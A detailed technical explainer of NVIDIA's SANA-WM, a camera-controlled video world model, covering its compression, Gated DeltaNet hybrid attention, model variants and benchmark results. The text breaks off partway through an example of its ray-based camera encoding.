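# SANA-WM, NVIDIA's open world model for minute-long video

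## What SANA-WM does and the ideas needed to understand it

SANA-WM generates up to a minute of video from three things the user supplies: one picture, a written description of the scene and a camera path. The video shows the scene roughly as a camera following that path would film it. Haoyi Zhu and eight co-authors at NVIDIA published the model on 14 May 2026. A full-length video has 961 frames, which is the starting picture plus 60 seconds at 16 frames a second (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SANA-WM*). Its resolution is 720p (in practice 1280 by 704 pixels). The generator has 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and runs on a single GPU.

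NVIDIA calls SANA-WM a world model, a term with several meanings. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), from the video company Runway, defines a world model as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to simulate what happens next there. Some world models predict only an abstract summary of the future, not images, which is enough for planning. Here the term means a model that predicts, as video, how an environment will look as an agent acts or a camera moves in it. Given a photograph of a corridor and a path that runs to the end and turns left, such a model has to invent a plausible side passage. If the path then doubles back, the model has to show the same corridor again.

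The Robbyant Team's *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), the paper behind a rival system called LingBot-World, puts the training goal in one line:

$$\max_\theta\; \text{average of } \log p_\theta(\text{next } L \text{ frames} \mid \text{earlier frames, controls})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the probability of the next $L$ frames of real footage, given the frames before them and the controls that apply during them. In SANA-WM the controls are camera positions and directions.

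### Describing a camera path in numbers

A camera pose is where the camera is and which way it points. Position takes three numbers and rotation takes three more (turning, tilting and rolling), so a pose has "six degrees of freedom", or 6-DoF. A camera trajectory is a sequence of poses, one per frame, so a full minute needs 961 poses. According to NVLabs' *SANA-WM*, NVIDIA's documentation for the code, the code takes each pose as a 4-by-4 matrix that holds both rotation and position.

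Writing 961 matrices is tedious, so the code also accepts a string of keys. One of NVIDIA's examples is `w-80,jw-40,w-40,lw-60,w-100`, which moves the camera forward for 80 frames, forward while turning left for 40, straight ahead for 40, forward while turning right for 60, and straight ahead for 100, for a total of 320 frames, or 20 seconds. At the example's setting of 1.2 degrees per frame, the camera turns 48 degrees left and later 72 degrees right, so it ends up facing 24 degrees to the right of its starting direction.

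The model also needs the camera's intrinsics, because the same camera path looks different through different lenses. The intrinsics are two focal lengths and the coordinates of the image centre, all in pixels. For an image of width $W$ and horizontal focal length $f_x$, the horizontal field of view is $2\arctan(W/2f_x)$. With a width of 1280 pixels, a focal length of 640 gives 90 degrees and one of 1280 gives about 53. Turning the camera by 10 degrees moves an object in the middle of the picture by 113 pixels at the shorter focal length and 226 at the longer one. If the user leaves the intrinsics out, NVIDIA's code estimates them from the starting picture, and it stops if the resulting field of view falls outside 25 to 120 degrees.

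Distance is harder to measure from video than rotation. A degree means the same thing in every video, but footage alone does not show whether the camera moved ten centimetres through a doll's house or two metres through a real one. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on poses at metric scale, meaning distances are in real metres instead of units that differ from clip to clip.

### What camera control adds, and what it leaves out

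An ordinary text-to-video model takes a sentence such as "The camera pans left" as input. This does not specify how far, how fast or when the camera should pan, so two runs with the same sentence may pan quite differently. A camera trajectory specifies the movement frame by frame. It also lets users check the result by recovering the camera's movement from the finished video and comparing it with the requested trajectory.

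The Robbyant team draws the contrast more sharply and calls ordinary video generators "dreamers" rather than "simulators". This gives world models somewhat too much credit. SANA-WM lets the user control the path, but like ordinary video generators, it predicts the scene from what its training footage makes likely. Zhu and colleagues also list the lack of an explicit 3D memory of the scene among its limitations.

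The other kind of model is a simulator that responds to the actions of a robot, a car or a game character. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced four such models under the name Cosmos 3. PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, describes how they interact with a policy, a model that picks the next action from what its sensors register. The policy sends an action, the simulator generates the next short piece of video, and the policy uses that video as its new observation to pick another action. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, covers systems that train policies entirely inside such generated video, including one that refines robot-arm policies without using a real robot.

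SANA-WM's camera can travel through a kitchen, but the model has no input for actions such as picking up a cup. Although the letter keys look like game controls, the software turns them into camera poses before generation starts, and the model receives only the poses from them. Runway similarly offers separate models for exploring scenes and for robot manipulation, and Zhu and colleagues leave robot actions to future work.

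### From noise to video

A minute of raw video at this size, with three colour values per pixel, comes to about 2.6 billion numbers. SANA-WM works instead on a compressed version produced by a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks. One network compresses the video into a small grid of numbers called latents, and the other expands the latents back into pixels. According to *SANA-WM*, the guide to running the model in the serving software SGLang, each cell of the grid covers 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, so a 1280-by-704 picture becomes 40 by 22 cells, or 880. The starting picture gets its own time step, or latent frame, and each later latent frame covers eight ordinary frames, so 961 frames shrink to 121 latent frames.

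Each cell is a token, the unit the main network processes, and contains 128 numbers. The full minute is 106,480 tokens, which is still a lot, but the compression is unusually strong. The much larger model Wan 14B has to process over 75,000 tokens for five seconds of 720p video, according to *SANA-Video* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

To make new latents, SANA-WM starts from random noise and removes it gradually. This is diffusion, and SANA-WM uses the variant known as flow matching. During training, one takes the latents $z$ of a real video, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two in a proportion $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. *OnlineWM* (2026), a paper on training another world model, gives the standard form:

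$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - z$$

The network receives the mixture $z_\sigma$ and learns to predict $v$, the direction from data to noise. Following $v$ backwards leads from noise to data. For example, if the clean value is the number 2 and the noise is −1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and $v$ is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting $v$ from the noise gives −1 − (−3) = 2, the clean value.

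The sampler would need only one step if the network's prediction were perfect, but at the start of generation nearly any video is still possible, so the network's best prediction points towards a blurry average of them all. The sampler therefore takes a small step, computes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner latents, and repeats. NVIDIA's code does this 60 times by default. In SANA-Video, the predecessor of SANA-WM, Chen and colleagues keep the starting picture fixed by setting the noise on the first frame to zero, so the remaining frames form around a clean picture.

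A diffusion transformer makes these predictions. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, but this one takes noisy video tokens, the text and the camera path, and outputs a direction for every video token. The tokens exchange information through attention. If a door appears in second 3 and again in second 40, attention lets the later tokens use information from the earlier ones. Standard attention, called softmax attention, compares each token with every other. For 106,480 tokens, that means about 11 billion comparisons each time the network applies it, and doubling the video's length quadruples that number. Most of SANA-WM's layers instead use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the video's length.

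### Why a minute was hard

By early 2026 several open systems could generate a minute of video that responded to controls. LingBot-World was one of them, although its paper described coherence over a minute as an unsolved problem for standard diffusion models. The obstacle was largely the hardware required. Of the four open rivals that Zhu and colleagues tested, three had between 5 and 28 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs each. The fourth, Infinite-World, had 1.3 billion parameters and ran on one GPU, but at a lower resolution of 480p. Hardware requirements have since eased. Robbyant's *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (July 2026) pairs its 14-billion-parameter model with a 1.3-billion-parameter one for a single GPU.

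An alternative that takes less compute is to train a fast "student" model on the guidance of a model that makes good five-second clips, then have the student keep extending its own output until it reaches a minute. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026) explains why this tends to go wrong. Small errors in early frames compound over dozens of extensions. The teacher also can't assess anything longer than its own clips, so its guidance can correct flaws within five seconds but can't ensure that a room in second 50 still matches the same room in second 5. Suitable footage is also scarce, because high-resolution single shots of more than 30 seconds are rare.

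Zhu and colleagues assume this weakness of short-clip teachers and do not run the experiment that would isolate it for their own generator. The best direct evidence came three months later, when *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) compared two students trained by identical recipes from teachers that differ only in how long a stretch of video they cover. Over a long run, video from the short-horizon teacher's student faded to 74% of its opening brightness, while video from the other student held at 101%. This result supports the assumption, although brightness is a crude measure and a poor guide to whether a scene keeps its layout.

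The researchers wanted to know whether they could train a camera-controlled model directly on minute-long video, with good visual quality, while keeping the data, training and hardware affordable. They used about 213,000 public clips and trained for 15 days on 64 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPUs. That is affordable by the field's standards, but not for most university departments.

### Where the model came from

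SANA-WM is the third step in a line of work on making generation more efficient, and Enze Xie, Junsong Chen and Song Han worked on all three steps. The first was *SANA*, an image generator from 2024. It compresses images 32-fold along each side, compared with 8-fold in earlier autoencoders, which leaves a sixteenth as many tokens. It also replaces all softmax attention with linear attention.

SANA-Video followed in 2025. Chen and colleagues trained the image model further on video until it could make five-second clips. The resulting model generated a 720p clip in 36 seconds on one H100, while Wan 14B took about 32 minutes. The team then extended the clips to a minute in a variant called LongSANA, which starts from the five-second model and trains on its own long output. Minute-long video was therefore not new in SANA-WM, and LongSANA is an example of the stretching that the SANA-WM paper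 argues against. SANA-WM starts from SANA-Video's trained weights and adds the camera path and training on real and rendered minute-long footage.

### Three versions and a refiner

"SANA-WM" refers to a small family of models that share the same 2.6-billion-parameter design, which this report calls the base generator. The models differ enough that a figure for one can be misleading if applied to another.

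The bidirectional model generates the whole clip at once, so each frame can use information from the frames before and after it, but the user must supply the entire camera path in advance. The full-step causal model generates the clip in chunks and uses only what came earlier, so the user can choose the next camera move after watching the last chunk. It is slow because it needs all 60 denoising steps for each chunk. Zhu and colleagues then used it to train a faster model by distillation, a method for reproducing a slow model's results in fewer steps. This distilled streaming model needs four steps per chunk. In SGLang's default setting, its chunks are three latent frames long, or 1.5 seconds of video.

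Any of these can pass its output to the refiner, an optional, separate model with 17 billion parameters that sharpens the picture. The refiner is more than six times the size of the generator, so it is fair to call SANA-WM "a 2.6-billion-parameter model" only for results produced without the refiner.

| Version | How it generates | Denoising steps | Well-known figure from this version |
|---|---|---|---|
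| Bidirectional model | Whole clip at once | 60 | None |
| Full-step causal model | Chunk by chunk, from the past | 60 per chunk | With the refiner: 4.5 degrees of rotation error; 36 times the throughput of LingBot-World |
| Distilled streaming model | Chunk by chunk, from the past | 4 per chunk | 34 seconds to denoise a one-minute clip on one RTX 5090, a consumer card |

Rotation error is the average angle between the camera direction that the user requested and the one recovered from the video. The 4.5-degree error is for the easier of the authors' two sets of camera paths. A single run can't achieve both that accuracy and the 34-second time, because the accuracy figure needs 60 steps per chunk and the refiner, while the speed figure comes from the four-step model with its numbers rounded to four bits. SGLang's guide recommends the bidirectional model for the best quality in a clip of fixed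 length and the distilled streaming model for long or interactive sessions.

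## Fitting a minute of video into memory

SANA-WM turns a minute of video into 106,480 tokens. A more ordinary compressor, such as the one from Wan 2.1 that SANA-Video used for its 480p clips, would lead to about eight times as many. The Wan compressor shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and the transformer then groups the result into 2-by-2 patches, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. A 1280-by-704 picture becomes 80 by 44 tokens, or 3,520, and 961 frames become 241 latent frames, for a total of 848,320 tokens. A softmax layer would have to make about 720 billion comparisons instead of 11 billion.

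SANA-WM gets its eightfold saving from the VAE of LTX-2, Lightricks' generator of video with sound. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) builds on the latent space of an older model, which *LTX-Video* (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The older model's VAE already had SANA-WM's compression factors of 32 and 8, and NVIDIA's model card *SANA Video 2B 720p* lists them for the LTX-2 version. The factor of 32 also explains why "720p" here means 704 lines, a multiple of 32, instead of 720.

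The LTX VAE produces an eighth as many tokens as the Wan VAE, but each token holds 128 numbers instead of 64, so there are a quarter as many numbers in total. It compresses raw pixels 192 to 1, compared with 48 to 1 for the Wan VAE. Fewer, larger tokens suit a transformer well because the compute needed for attention depends mainly on the number of tokens.

Most video generators compress video into latents and then group the latents into patches, which only stacks numbers that partly repeat one another. HaCohen and colleagues moved the grouping to the front of the VAE, so that the VAE learns to fill all 128 channels with useful information. Their encoder is also causal, so it uses only the current and earlier frames. They found that non-causal VAEs reach good reconstruction more easily, but a causal one makes it simpler to start a video from a given picture, as SANA-WM does.

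The compression loses detail. SANA-Video measured this loss by compressing and restoring small test videos with several VAEs, then comparing the results with the originals. It reported the similarity as PSNR in decibels, where higher is closer. Wan 2.1's VAE scored 34.41 and the original LTX VAE scored 32.26, which corresponds to about 1.6 times as much squared error for LTX. Each latent frame also spans half a second of SANA-WM's video, so fast camera movement within it is easy to lose.

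Another reason for caution was Chen and colleagues' argument that a small diffusion model struggles to predict many numbers per token. They had built a VAE with only 32 per token for their own 720p model. SANA-WM's designers accepted 128 to get half as many tokens as that VAE would have produced.

### What attention has to store

Even 106,480 tokens are a burden for softmax attention. In each attention layer the network computes three vectors for every token: a key, a value and a query. The key works like an address and the value like the content stored there. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with all the keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the keys that match best:

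$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}}\; v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}}}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $D$ is the dimension of the vectors. A model that generates video chunk by chunk reuses the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new chunk, so it stores them in a KV cache, which grows with the video.

Each of SANA-WM's layers is 2,240 numbers wide, so one layer's cache for a full minute would hold 106,480 × 2 × 2,240 numbers, or about 477 million. At two bytes per number, that is 0.95 GB. The network has 20 such layers, so the total would be about 19 GB. These figures are calculated from the model's published dimensions, not measured.

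Linear attention avoids the cache by changing how it compares queries with keys. The exponential in the formula ties each query to each key, so the layer has to revisit every key whenever a new query arrives. SANA-Video replaces the exponential with a simple product, $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The sum then rearranges:

$$\sum_j v_j\,\big(\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q)\big) = \Big(\sum_j v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top\Big)\,\phi(q)$$

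The part in large brackets does not depend on the query. The layer can compute it once, keep it as a matrix and add to it as new frames arrive. Writing $A_t$ for this matrix after latent frame $t$, and $V_t$, $K_t$ and $Q_t$ for the values, keys and queries of all tokens in that frame, Zhu and colleagues give the rule as

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + V_t\,\phi(K_t)^\top, \qquad O_t = A_t\,\phi(Q_t)$$

The full version also divides each output by the query's total match with all the keys so far, so the result is an average rather than a sum.

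The matrix $A_t$, called the state, has the same size after one second as after sixty. SANA-WM splits each layer into 20 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with vectors of length 112. The state therefore holds 20 × 112 × 112 = 250,880 numbers, about 1,900 times fewer than a softmax layer caches for one minute of video. It takes up as much memory as the keys and values of 56 tokens, while a single latent frame has 880 tokens.

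Measurements on SANA-Video agree with the arithmetic. At 480p, Chen and colleagues measured 7.2 GB of memory use for their linear-attention version at every length they tried, up to 65 seconds. With full softmax attention, memory use climbed to 76 GB and then exceeded the GPU's capacity. Linear attention also generated five-second clips twice as fast at 480p and four times as fast at 720p.

### Why a plain running sum goes wrong

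If information is only ever added to the matrix, the first frame's contribution has the same weight in second 50 as in second 1, however irrelevant it has become, and the state keeps growing. According to Zhu and colleagues, over a minute this growth makes the video drift and training unstable.

Capacity is also a problem. A matrix can return a stored value exactly only if the other keys are at right angles to the one in the query, and a 112-dimensional space has at most 112 such directions. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that "memory collisions" are inevitable once a sequence has more tokens than the space has dimensions. A language model reaches that point after a sentence or a few paragraphs, while SANA-WM reaches it within the first latent frame, which writes 880 values into every head.

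Linear attention is also poor at fine local detail. Chen and colleagues found that it spread its weight over many tokens, while softmax attention concentrated on a few nearby ones. To counter this, they added position information to SANA-Video, along with a small convolution over time that mixes each frame with its neighbours. The convolution raised the total score on VBench, a standard set of video-quality tests, from 80.94 to 81.71. SANA-WM keeps convolutions of this kind, so its recurrent state has to carry somewhat more than the recent past's contribution to the matrix. The convolutions partly solve local blur outside the attention layers, but they do not solve forgetting.

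### Fading and correcting

SANA-WM replaces the running sum with Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which Yang and colleagues designed for language models. GDN adds a decay gate, which fades everything already stored in the state, and the delta rule, which corrects only the error in the value stored under one key.

To see the difference, suppose the state is a row of two numbers and there are two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Writing the value 5 under the first key and 3 under the second gives the state (5, 3). The scene then changes, and the value under the first key should become 9.

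- The plain sum adds 9 and produces (14, 3). Dividing by the number of writes under that key gives 7, a blend of the old value and the new one.
- The delta rule first reads the old value, 5, finds that it is 4 too low, and adds 4. The state becomes (9, 3), with the second value untouched.
- With a decay of 0.9 as well, the layer fades the state to (4.5, 2.7) before making the correction, and ends with (9, 2.7).

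In general form, for a token with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$, the update is

$$S_i = \gamma_i S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,\big(v_i - \gamma_i S_{i-1}k_i\big)\,k_i^\top$$

The decay gate $\gamma_i$ and the gate $\beta_i$, which sets how much of the error to correct, both lie between 0 and 1. With $\beta_i = 0.5$, the first entry in the example without decay would move only halfway, to 7. The network computes both gates from the content of the video, so it can learn to clear the state when the scene changes and keep it when the scene stays the same. Small differences in $\gamma$ have large effects over a minute. Across 120 updates, a constant decay of 0.99 per latent frame leaves 30% of the first frame's contribution, while 0.9 leaves almost none.

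The delta rule does not eliminate collisions between keys. Writing 9 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), to the state (5, 3) gives about (7.2, 5.9). The third key now returns 9, but the values stored under the first two have changed because the new key overlaps both. No update rule can store unlimited independent facts in a matrix of fixed size, but GDN is better at selecting which facts to discard.

Yang and colleagues tested this on language models with 1.3 billion parameters by planting a number in a long text and asking for it afterwards. At about 4,000 tokens, a model with only the delta rule recovered the number 18.6% of the time, one with only decay (Mamba2) 56.2%, and GDN 92.2%, but at 8,000 tokens GDN fell to 29.6%. On an easier task, finding a pass-key, the model with only the delta rule still scored 98.8% at 8,000 tokens and GDN 91.8%, so decay lowers recall when nothing in the text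 needs forgetting. Neighbouring video frames are far more repetitive than text, so these percentages do not apply to SANA-WM. Combining the two operations probably still helps a lot, though, and exact recall probably still fails at some length.

### One update per latent frame

GDN was built for language models, which read tokens in order, so it updates its state after each token. The patches of a video frame have no natural order, and 106,480 updates in a row would leave most of a GPU's parallel capacity unused. Zhu and colleagues instead update the state once per latent frame, or 121 times for a minute of video.

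To get the rule, apply the correction above to every token of frame $t$ at once, with each token reading the same faded state $\gamma_t S_{t-1}$. With $N$ tokens in the frame, the sum of the corrections is

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + \sum_{s=1}^{N} \beta_{t,s}\,\big(v_{t,s} - \gamma_t S_{t-1}k_{t,s}\big)\,k_{t,s}^\top$$

Every term contains either the old state or a new value. Collecting the two kinds separately gives

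$$S_t = S_{t-1}M_t + U_t$$

$$M_t = \gamma_t\,(I - A_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{s} \beta_{t,s}\,k_{t,s}k_{t,s}^\top, \qquad U_t = \sum_{s} \beta_{t,s}\,v_{t,s}k_{t,s}^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A_t$ is now the overlap among the frame's keys instead of the running sum from before. $M_t$ determines what happens to the old content, and $U_t$ is the new content.

This simple sum can overshoot the correct value by more with each frame. Suppose a frame shows only a blank wall, so that all 880 tokens have the same key, and the state holds 5 where it should hold 9. The correction from each token is to add 4. Together they add 3,520, and the state jumps to 3,525. In the next frame of the same wall, the state is 3,516 too high, and subtracting that amount once for each token takes it to about minus 3 million.

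Zhu and colleagues prevent this by shrinking the keys. Their argument runs through the trace of $A_t$, the sum of the entries on its diagonal, which equals $\sum_s \beta_{t,s}\lVert k_{t,s}\rVert^2$:

1. Before any shrinking, normalization gives each key a squared length of at most $D$, which is 112. The factors $\beta$ are at most 1, so the trace is at most $N \times D$, or 98,560.
2. Dividing every key by $\sqrt{DN}$ divides the trace by $DN$, so it is now at most 1. (The paper writes the factor as $1/\sqrt{DS}$, with $S$ for the number of tokens in a frame.)
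3. $A_t$ has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue can't exceed the trace. All eigenvalues of $A_t$ therefore lie between 0 and 1, and so do those of $I - A_t$.
4. Multiplying the old state by $M_t$ can then shrink it or leave it alone, but can never enlarge it.

This prevents the state from growing through repeated multiplication, but it does not cap the state's size. If the decay gate stayed at exactly 1, new content could still accumulate frame by frame, as it does in the plain sum. If the gate stays below 1 by a fixed margin and the new content is bounded, the state is bounded too.

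Zhu and colleagues tested how key scaling affects stability by training three versions of an all-GDN network from the same starting weights on 81-frame clips. The network trained normally when keys were divided by $\sqrt{DN}$. When keys were divided only by $\sqrt{D}$, the usual choice for language models, training produced invalid numbers at step 16. With no scaling, it produced them at step 1.

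The order of those failures is consistent with a worst-case calculation. An 81-frame clip has 11 latent frames, so the state passes through ten transitions after the first frame. In the worst case, each transition multiplies the state by about 880 with the usual scaling and by nearly 100,000 without any. Ten multiplications by 100,000 produce a number too large for the standard 32-bit format, but ten by 880 do not. Real keys never line up badly enough to reach the worst case, but the calculation shows that the margin for error was small.

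The same bound that makes the update safe also limits how much old content each frame can replace. The eigenvalues of $A_t$ are the fractions of old content that a frame replaces in each of a head's 112 directions, and they add up to at most 1. A frame can therefore replace everything stored in one direction, or just under 1% in every direction. This makes the delta rule quite gentle and leaves much of the forgetting to the decay gate, which applies to a whole head at once and so fades useful details along with stale ones.

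Xi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Video DeltaNet*, criticize the frame-wise sum from another side. Since every token reads the same old state, tokens with overlapping keys correct the same error without taking one another into account. Shrinking the keys keeps the result stable but does not make the corrections agree. Xi and colleagues instead look for the one new state that best fits all the frame's values while staying close to the faded old state $\bar S_t$. The solution is

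$$S_t = (\bar S_t + U_t)\,(I + A_t)^{-1}$$

In the blank-wall example, this gives (5 + 880 × 9) / 881, or 8.995, without shrinking the keys. The old content can't grow under this rule either. The rule requires inverting a small matrix for every head and frame, which the team does in a custom GPU program.

The joint update looks like the better rule in theory, but it is hard to say how much SANA-WM loses without it. Xi and colleagues built their joint update into a different model, MiniMax H3, and compared the result with dense and sparse softmax attention. Their model also combines linear and softmax attention differently from SANA-WM, so even a direct comparison of the two systems would not isolate the effect of the joint update.

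### Keeping some exact attention

Of SANA-WM's 20 layers, 15 use GDN and five use softmax attention, with one softmax layer after every three GDN layers. Zhu and colleagues first trained the network with GDN in every layer, then replaced GDN with softmax attention in every fourth layer, keeping the trained weights that produce the queries, keys, values and outputs.

The softmax layers can look up a specific token however long ago it appeared. If a red door passes out of view in second 3, its keys and values are still in the cache, unchanged, in second 50. In a GDN layer, any remaining information about the door has by then gone through more than 90 transitions and shares a matrix with information about everything since.

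The influence of every token on every other can be written as a table with 106,480 rows and columns. In plain linear attention over a whole clip, each head builds this table from vectors of length 112, so the table's rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns it can contain) is at most 112. Softmax attention has no such limit. *SANA-Video 2.0* (2026) describes larger relatives of SANA-Video, with 5 and 14 billion parameters, that use the same ratio of three linear layers to one softmax layer. It credits the softmax layers with restoring "full-rank token interactions".

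Two models in the family use the three-to-one ratio, which suggests it works well enough, but Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with other ratios, so it may not be the best. Other designers have combined the two kinds of attention differently. Yang and colleagues combined GDN with softmax attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, and found that this improved both speed and results in language models. Xi and colleagues put both kinds of attention into each layer. Softmax handles neighbouring frames and the first and last frames of the clip, and linear attention handles everything further away. In their design, softmax supplies fine local detail and the compressed state supplies long memory, which is nearly the reverse of their roles in SANA-WM's bidirectional model.

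By the same arithmetic as before, the caches of the five softmax layers take about 4.8 GB for a full minute, compared with 19 GB for 20 layers, and they keep growing if the video continues. For the distilled streaming model, Zhu and colleagues therefore let the softmax layers attend only to the first latent frame and a window of recent ones. Memory use then stays constant however long the video runs, but once the window has moved past the red door, the exact record of it is gone and the model can recreate the door only from the GDN state.

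### Forwards, backwards and in chunks

A recurrence runs in one direction, from the past to the future, but the bidirectional model lets each frame use the whole clip. The model therefore runs the recurrence twice, once from the first latent frame to the last and once in reverse, and adds the results. Frame 60 then receives a summary of earlier frames from the first pass and a summary of later frames from the second.

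The chunk-by-chunk versions can't use frames that don't exist yet, but the frames within a chunk are generated together, so they can use information from each other. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the forward pass unchanged and restart the backward pass at every chunk boundary. If a chunk consists of latent frames 31, 32 and 33, the forward pass gives frame 31 information from every frame up to and including itself, and the backward pass adds information from frames 32 and 33, but not from frame 34. When the chunk is finished, a GDN layer needs to pass on only its forward state and a little context for the convolutions.

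The form of the update has another useful property. Applying it to two frames in a row gives

$$S_2 = S_0\,M_1M_2 + (U_1M_2 + U_2)$$

Like a single update, this multiplies the old state by one matrix and adds another. Any stretch of video therefore reduces to two matrices per head, however many frames it contains. NVIDIA uses this to split a minute of video across GPUs during training.

Outside researchers have used it to change the model's memory without retraining. In *HLA-WM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) store the two matrices for each chunk that the distilled streaming model generates. When the camera returns to an earlier place, they rebuild the state from the relevant chunks and skip the unrelated ones in between, whose updates would otherwise have weakened the state's record of the scene. The stored history for a minute of video takes 2.15 GiB, which they put at a twelfth of a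 full KV cache. That implies a cache of about 26 GiB, more than the 18 GiB (19 GB) calculated above, perhaps because SANA-WM also has a separate set of keys and values for the camera.

### What each change gained and cost

Zhu and colleagues added the new VAE and the new attention to SANA-Video one after the other and measured the effect on five-second clips. They scored the results on VBench-I2V, a version of VBench for videos that start from a picture, and timed a single denoising step on one H100. These models had not yet had the camera-path training, so they are precursors of the base generator, not any of its three released versions.

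| | SANA-Video | With LTX-2 VAE | With LTX-2 VAE and hybrid attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 480p | 720p | 720p |
| Attention | Running sum | Running sum | GDN and softmax |
| Video quality | 0.7683 | 0.7697 | 0.7834 |
| Match to starting picture and camera instruction | 0.9073 | 0.9082 | 0.9226 |
| Total score | 0.8378 | 0.8390 | 0.8530 |
| Camera-motion score | 0.4755 | 0.3942 | 0.4343 |
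| Memory (GiB) | 8.90 | 5.40 | 5.68 |
| Time per denoising step (ms) | 1,266.6 | 371.7 | 433.2 |

Switching from Wan's VAE to LTX-2's brought nearly all the savings. Memory fell by 39% and each step became 3.4 times as fast, even though the resolution rose from 480p to 720p. The speed-up roughly matches the drop in tokens. Assuming the usual 2-by-2 patches, an 81-frame clip has 32,760 tokens at 480p with Wan's VAE and 9,680 at 720p with LTX-2's, a ratio of 3.4. The total score barely changed, so the overall result shows no sign that a small model struggles with 128 numbers per token.

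The camera-motion score, which covers camera movements requested in the text, fell by 17% with the new VAE. Hybrid attention recovered about half of that loss, leaving the final model 9% below SANA-Video. The score for aesthetic quality also fell, from 0.5738 to 0.5395, then partly recovered to 0.5649. A plausible cause of the weaker camera motion is that each latent frame now covers eight frames instead of four, but the switch also changed the resolution, and Zhu and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The loss matters because camera control is the model's main selling point, and the later camera-path training had to make up for it.

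Hybrid attention improved the total score by 0.014, with the clearest gains in how consistent the subject looked throughout the clip and how well it matched the starting picture. It used 5% more memory and made each step 17% slower. The comparison can't separate the effect of GDN from that of the softmax layers, because both were added at the same time.

Five seconds is also too short to test the main argument for either of them. The running sum is supposed to fail over a minute, but a five-second clip has only 11 latent frames. The extra compute is just as hard to extrapolate from five seconds to a minute. A minute has 11 times as many tokens, so the GDN layers need 11 times as much compute and the softmax layers, if they attend to the whole video, need 121 times as much.

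A separate scaling test reached a minute but measured only time and memory. Zhu and colleagues ran single steps of chunk-by-chunk generation on an H100 with different kinds of attention, keeping the resolution, camera inputs and feed-forward layers the same. The version with softmax attention in every layer ran out of memory at 60 seconds, while the versions with recurrent layers did not. In the main benchmark, the full-step causal model generated its one-minute videos with peak memory use of 51.1 GB, without the refiner.

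The failure of the all-softmax version is good evidence that NVIDIA's implementation of it would not fit on one H100, but weaker evidence that softmax can't handle a minute of video on such a card. A cache of 19 GB, or even 26 GiB, leaves much of an 80 GB card free, so the weights, the intermediate results and the details of the code must have contributed to the failure. Restricting every softmax layer to a window of recent frames would also have kept memory constant, but then nothing in the network would carry information from the start of the video through to the end.

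## Making the video follow a camera path

A minute of video has 961 camera poses but only 121 latent frames, so each latent frame after the first covers eight poses. At the default turning speed of 1.2 degrees per frame in NVIDIA's documentation, the camera turns 9.6 degrees within one latent frame. With a focal length of 640 pixels, that shifts an object in the middle of the picture by about 108 pixels, more than three times the width of a token.

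Sideways movement can matter just as much. At the default speed of 0.05 units per frame, the camera moves 40 centimetres per latent frame if the units are metres. Moving sideways by that distance shifts an object two metres away by 128 pixels and an object 20 metres away by 13.

One pose per latent frame is therefore too coarse to distinguish a steady turn from a camera that holds still for six frames and then turns quickly to the same direction. But a pose every half-second is usually enough for relating viewpoints many seconds apart, which the model also has to do. Zhu and colleagues split the work between two branches. The coarse branch uses UCPE, which gives each token one pose and compares viewpoints across the clip. The fine branch uses Plücker ray maps, which describe all eight poses, to supply the motion inside each latent frame.

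### From a pixel to a ray

Every pixel corresponds to a ray, a straight line from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. *Unified Camera Positional Encoding for Controlled Video Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UCPE, which builds on this fact by attaching a ray to every token.

As an example, take a 1280-by-704 picture with a focal length of 640 pixels and its centre at (640, 352). The axes point right, down and forward. The camera faces straight along the world's forward axis and stands two metres to the right of the world's origin, so its position is $o = (2, 0, 0)$. For the pixel at (1120, 352), the calculation goes as follows:

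1. The intrinsics turn the pixel into a direction. The pixel is 480 pixels right of centre, and 480 / 640 = 0.75, so the direction is (0.75, 0, 1). Dividing by its length, 1.25, gives (0.6, 0, 0.8).
2. The pose places this direction in the world. The camera's rotation turns it, and the camera's position becomes the start of the ray. In this example the camera has not turned, so the ray starts at (2, 0, 0) and has direction $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$.
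3. The ray gets its own set of axes. Its forward axis is $z = d$. Its sideways axis $x$ is at right angles to both $z$ and the camera's vertical axis, and its third axis $y$ is at right angles to the other two. Here $x = (0.8, 0, -0.6)$ and $y = (0, 1, 0)$.
4. These axes and the starting point define a 4-by-4 matrix $D$, which converts world coordinates into the ray's own coordinates:

$$D = \begin{bmatrix} B^\top & -B^\top o \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = [\,x \;\; y \;\; z\,]$$

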